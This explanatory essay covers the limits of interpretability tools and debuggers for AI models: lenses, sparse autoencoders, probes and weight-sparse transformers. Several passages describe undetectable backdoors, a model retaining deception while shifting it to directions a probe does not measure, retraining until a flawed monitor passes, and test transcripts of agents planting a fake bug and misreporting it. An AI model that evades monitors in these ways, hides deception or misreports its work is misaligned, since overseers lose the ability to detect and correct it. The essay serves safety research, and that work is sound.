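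A model with a limited context and no outside memory has a finite number of possible states, even when it writes a long answer. Without random draws, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. An agent that can write files, however, can use the disk as memory to carry out any program, and it can wait for messages from people whose replies no debugger can compute. Undecidability strictly applies only to an idealised agent with unlimited storage, but even with a finite disk, a real agent has far too many possible states for anyone to check.

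Rice's theorem rules out only an inspector that gives a correct result for every program. An inspector that sometimes returns "don't know" is still possible, and programmers do prove things about particular programs. Questions with a time limit are also easier. A debugger can find out whether an agent will delete a file within its next 1,000 steps, in a given copy of its environment and with given random draws, by running it for 1,000 steps.

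Nor does the theorem prevent good estimates of probability. Suppose a builder wants to know how often an agent deletes a file in its first 1,000 steps, over the tasks that users send it. If *p* is the true rate and *p̂* is the rate in *n* independent test runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 738 test runs, the estimate of a system's failure rate will be within 5 percentage points at least 95% of the time. The same number of runs is enough for a thermostat or a model with trillions of weights. But the test tasks must resemble the real ones, and they no longer will if users change what they ask. An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. And an error of 5 points is far too large for measuring failures that happen once in a million uses.

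Much of the disagreement is about which standard to apply. Yampolskiy calls a system highly monitorable only if an observer can accurately predict its capabilities for every possible input. A tool that forecasts ordinary sessions well but a few unusual ones badly would not meet that standard, though most developers would still want it.

### Computations without a shortcut

Yampolskiy also relies on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that some calculations have no shortcut. Adding up the numbers from 1 to a million does have one, because the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the total at once. But if you scramble a number with a cryptographic hash, scramble the result, and repeat this a million times, the only known way to get the final value is to do all the steps.

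*The limited upside of interpretability* argues against tools that read a model's internal state, on the grounds that the behaviour of an advanced agent in its environment will plausibly be irreducible. The most efficient way to predict that behaviour would then generally be to run the agent in that exact environment, and a forecast from activations could not reliably improve on doing so.

How early a probe can forecast a model's answer depends on the question. Boppana and colleagues trained probes that could predict answers to recall questions almost from the start, but forecasts for graduate science problems improved only as the model worked. This is roughly what one would expect if shortcuts exist for easy questions and become scarcer as the work gets harder. Forecasts may therefore be weakest on the tasks for which people most want an advanced model.

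A debugger can make a sensible forecast even when a calculation has no shortcut. Suppose an agent will delete a file only if the last digit of that repeatedly scrambled number is even. A debugger could not determine the outcome before the agent finishes, but it could correctly give the chance of deletion as 50%. *The limited upside of interpretability* itself accepts that coarse models could make robust predictions about new situations if those predictions are limited in scope. Weather forecasters do this without tracking individual molecules.

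A debugger attached to one model may record only part of an agent's processing. Yampolskiy applies to AI the extended mind hypothesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that a notebook can be part of a person's thinking. An AI system might likewise do some of its processing in databases, networks or other AI systems. Developers can extend the recording to systems they own, but if an agent depends on another company's model, they can never inspect the whole agent.

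Visual debuggers are even more limited against deliberate sabotage. Yampolskiy describes work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on classifiers with a secret backdoor, which lets whoever trained the classifier change its answer to any input by altering the input slightly. In the strongest version, even someone with the complete code has no efficient way to tell the sabotaged classifier from an honestly trained one. A display that shows nothing suspicious therefore can't prove that a model from an untrusted supplier is safe. The result doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident.

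### What the display leaves out

Most failures in practice have more ordinary causes. Even a lens that passes its tests can leave out most of an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how much of an activation's variance a small set of Jacobian lens directions, usually at most 25, can reproduce. The share differs by layer but never exceeds 10%. Because variance is a squared length, removing a part that accounts for 10% of it leaves a vector about 95% (√0.9) as long as the original.

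Swapping "Soccer" and "Rugby" showed that this small part has a large effect on the model's output. But the model also uses the rest. In one experiment, Claude had to predict the next word of a story told in the past tense. It used the tense to choose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked when the story took place, so that the model had to name the tense, "past" did appear over the same text.

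Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens tends to miss automatic processing, and they can't predict which tasks it will cover. They point out that training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it also became automatic. For this and other reasons, they recommend the lens as one tool for monitoring a model but don't claim it is sufficient.

The noisy early layers are another gap. If the proportion were the same in Kimi K3, they would make up about 31 of its 93 layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain little that the model could put into words or hold such content in a form the lens can't read.

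The lens only has directions for single tokens, which may explain some of the failed swaps. Most of these swaps involved concepts whose lens directions were already weak. The paper includes a first attempt at finding directions for whole phrases.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar blind spot. Researchers use the term "dark matter" for everything in the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. If Sonnet has a billion, the dictionary contained about 3% of them.

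The way an autoencoder learns explains part of this gap. If a feature is present in a share *q* of tokens and has strength *s* when present, leaving it out adds about *qs*² to the average squared error. Compare a common feature with a rare one:

| | Share of tokens | Strength | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common feature | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rare feature | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.000001 |

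Although the rare feature is ten times as strong when it occurs, the training objective favors including the common one in the dictionary by a factor of 10,000. A larger dictionary would capture more rare features, but it would take more computation to train and more work to label. Even a larger dictionary could miss some information, because a model may store it in a form that no short sum of fixed directions can reproduce.

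Rare features matter to a debugger because many faults occur on unusual inputs. In the scrambled-spelling request for malicious software, for instance, error nodes hid what triggered the refusal. If Cammarata is right that most individual neurons have a readable meaning, using them would avoid the gap in the feed-forward networks.

A model may also use a concept that people have no word for. A label for such a feature would probably be a list of examples with no obvious rule, and a tool that writes sentences might replace the concept with the nearest familiar idea, much as it already invents names and details. If feature 31,207 is active before 80% of failures and only 2% of successes, it can still trigger an alarm, and steering can show whether it contributes to the failures. But it is hard to guess where else the feature might cause trouble without knowing what it stands for.

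Any summary short enough to read must also discard something, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. Much of the model's size is used for cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

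This is a good argument against summarising a whole model, but it is weaker against a debugger that explains one fault, because the explanation only has to distinguish the failed run from a similar one that worked. When Gemma gave the wrong range for a random number function, the cause was two parameter names, which is easy to state in a sentence. A fault that results from thousands of small influences might have no short explanation, and the debugger should then report that it found none.

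Some of these gaps are closing. Attribution graphs used to leave out how attention chooses its targets. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs on Neuronpedia with separate nodes for attention. These nodes list the pairs of features that make one position attend to another. So far, the graphs cover a model with only 1.7 billion weights.

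### Training against the display

A display is useful as a test only while the model has had no pressure to pass it. Suppose a probe detects deception from *w*·*h*, where *h* is an activation and *w* is the probe's direction. A developer could add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mu\,\max(0,\,w\cdot h)$$

Training can reduce the penalty by making the model less deceptive, or by keeping the deception and storing the same information in a direction that the probe doesn't measure. A residual stream 8,192 numbers wide has 8,191 independent directions at right angles to the probe's direction *w*. If deception raises the task score, moving the information keeps that gain while avoiding the penalty.

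Astral Codex Ten calls punishing a model for using a concept the "dumbest possible strategy" for using interpretability. During training, the model can store the concept elsewhere. That is harder once training is nearly complete, but the model can still reach the same result through related concepts. If it is penalized for representing cats as animals, it might use cats as a metaphor instead. Suppressing every such workaround would damage many unrelated abilities before it removed the original one.

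Developers can create the same problem without putting the probe into the loss. Imagine a training method that always produces a deceptive model, and a display that misses the deception 10% of the time. If developers retrain whenever the display raises an alarm, and the misses are independent, the chance that one of the first 20 models passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The released model would still be deceptive, even though the debugger's display showed no sign of it. Reports should therefore state how many versions failed before one passed.

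Telling a model to hide something has a weaker effect than training it to do so. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. This result is weak evidence about how a model would behave after thousands of training steps with a penalty for showing the concept.

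The argument for using interpretability in training is that finding a problem has little value if nobody may fix it. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour working on representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, and report that this approach made models more honest and more resistant to attack. Bhalla and colleagues restored a model's safeguards by subtracting an unwanted feature's score from the reward. A display may also suggest a change to training without becoming a training target itself, as when descriptions of activations helped Anthropic find its mismatched translations.

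Gurnee and colleagues tried a method called counterfactual reflection training. If a model reasons with the same directions it would use to speak, teaching it what to say about a situation should also change how it thinks in that situation. The researchers interrupted 10,000 tasks partway and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" A copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers after reading principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. They then trained the original model on those answers alone, without showing it the principles.

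In the tests, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test used transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. The model then had to write a progress report. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real, average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. In a second test, where the model had secret instructions to mislead users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions reversed only part of the drop.

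These results suggest that a theory built on the lens can improve a model's behaviour. The training never rewarded lens readings, so the lens was a fairly independent check on why the method worked. However, training made words such as "ethical" and "truth" more common in the model's lens, so seeing them there later would be less reassuring.

The sensible compromise is to keep some displays out of training and use them sparingly in testing. A second display gives little protection if it fails in the same cases as the first, as may happen with the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders. The developer also needs tests of behaviour that don't depend on either display.

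### How far interpretability can go

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers will ever explain large models neuron by neuron. They compare models to weather systems and brains, in which many weak interactions produce the behaviour, and they point to the field's poor record. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on another set of sentences. A group at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, but those parts explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns from a decade of such work to be "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to get fewer resources.

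That verdict is from May 2025 and now looks too harsh. Since then, tools that read activations have helped auditing agents find a planted flaw and have forecast what a model would learn from a preference dataset. But some of the scepticism still has support, since three such tools failed to improve predictions about naturally occurring faults in the CHIVE study. This dispute matters less for a debugger than it seems to, because probes, steering and persona vectors already work on patterns across many neurons, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

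In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues that interpretability has serious problems. One is that a search that finds no deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule it out. Nanda once believed that safety must depend on reading an AI's thoughts, because a deceptive AI could fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. He now thinks people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

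A reader of the post replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another answered that existing explanations dealt with small parts of models and covered perhaps 20 to 50% of those parts. Nanda added that a reconstruction can carry information its users don't know about, for example in the exact strengths of its features.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may catch what other methods miss. If a monitor that reads text misses 20% of bad sessions and one that reads activations misses 40%, together they miss 8%, provided their errors are independent. If the second monitor catches only sessions that the first already caught, together they still miss 20%. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. With monitors that each miss 20%, reaching that level would take five whose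 errors are independent, which would be hard to achieve.

Nanda would probably have started by monitoring a model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This makes tools that read the internal state more valuable, but not more accurate.

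Nanda's own team has also changed course. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes its move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work that researchers can test on current ones. One reason was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognised tests, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summed up the view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

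Amodei is much more hopeful. In April 2025 he bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, which he called an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a model for a tendency to lie or seek power, treat the problem, then scan again. He was hopeful because researchers had learned to find millions of features and trace circuits, and because several teams had found a planted flaw, some with the help of interpretability. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

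The results so far make that date look unlikely. Without access to the training data, Anthropic's auditing agents usually missed the planted reward-model flaw, even with a natural language autoencoder. The longer bet runs until 2030 to 2035 and remains open, partly because AI systems do a growing share of the research. Nanda likewise says he can't predict what large numbers of automated researchers might achieve.

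Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nanda objects to treating a clean scan as proof of safety. A scan that found most problems would be very useful to a developer, but it could still miss those in a model that had learned to hide them.

### Models built to be readable

Instead of improving the debugger, developers could build models that are easier to debug, as OpenAI attempted with its weight-sparse transformers. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to thousands of numbers in the residual stream. Training a weight-sparse model forces most of its weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, which a person can follow one at a time.

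Lin and colleagues worked with OpenAI to put one of these models on Neuronpedia. Their viewer draws the residual stream's channels as vertical lines running into and out of a neuron. Labelled neurons at the sides write to or read from the same channels. One neuron activates positively on the Python keyword "for" and negatively on the function "sorted", so its page shows examples for both signs.

The model handles only Python code, but making it readable still took work. Existing labelling tools gave vague descriptions such as "snippets of code", so Lin and colleagues wrote one that produces labels like "for loop and its iterable". They also had to simplify the sample programs, because comments and names that the model had never seen in training made the examples impossible to interpret. They warn that the work "has not yet been fully validated".

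The main drawback of sparse models is inefficiency. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights, has about 16,800 connections left, roughly four per row. A matrix this sparse would need 1,000 times as many entries to have as many working connections as the original. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a standard program would multiply all the zeros too. Specialised software can skip some of that work, but a sparse model of equal ability is still likely to need much more computing time to train and run.

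Sparse models also need interpreting. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are trying to explain individual weights in the OpenAI model for a site called Weightpedia. They set one weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples, and look for what the affected samples have in common. They want to be able to write a short Python function that predicts when a given weight matters. This is a much stricter test than finding a plausible label, and it would be a good test for ordinary models too.

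Weight-sparse models could also help settle whether explanations of a model must leave out too much. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, a readable model should do worse than today's models on the many odd cases that no simple rule covers, however much computing power its developers use. If readable models did as well, that would show that at least some of the complexity of today's models is unnecessary. Until someone builds a readable model that can do more than write Python, developers could try them on narrow jobs where a wrong answer has serious consequences and a small model is good enough.
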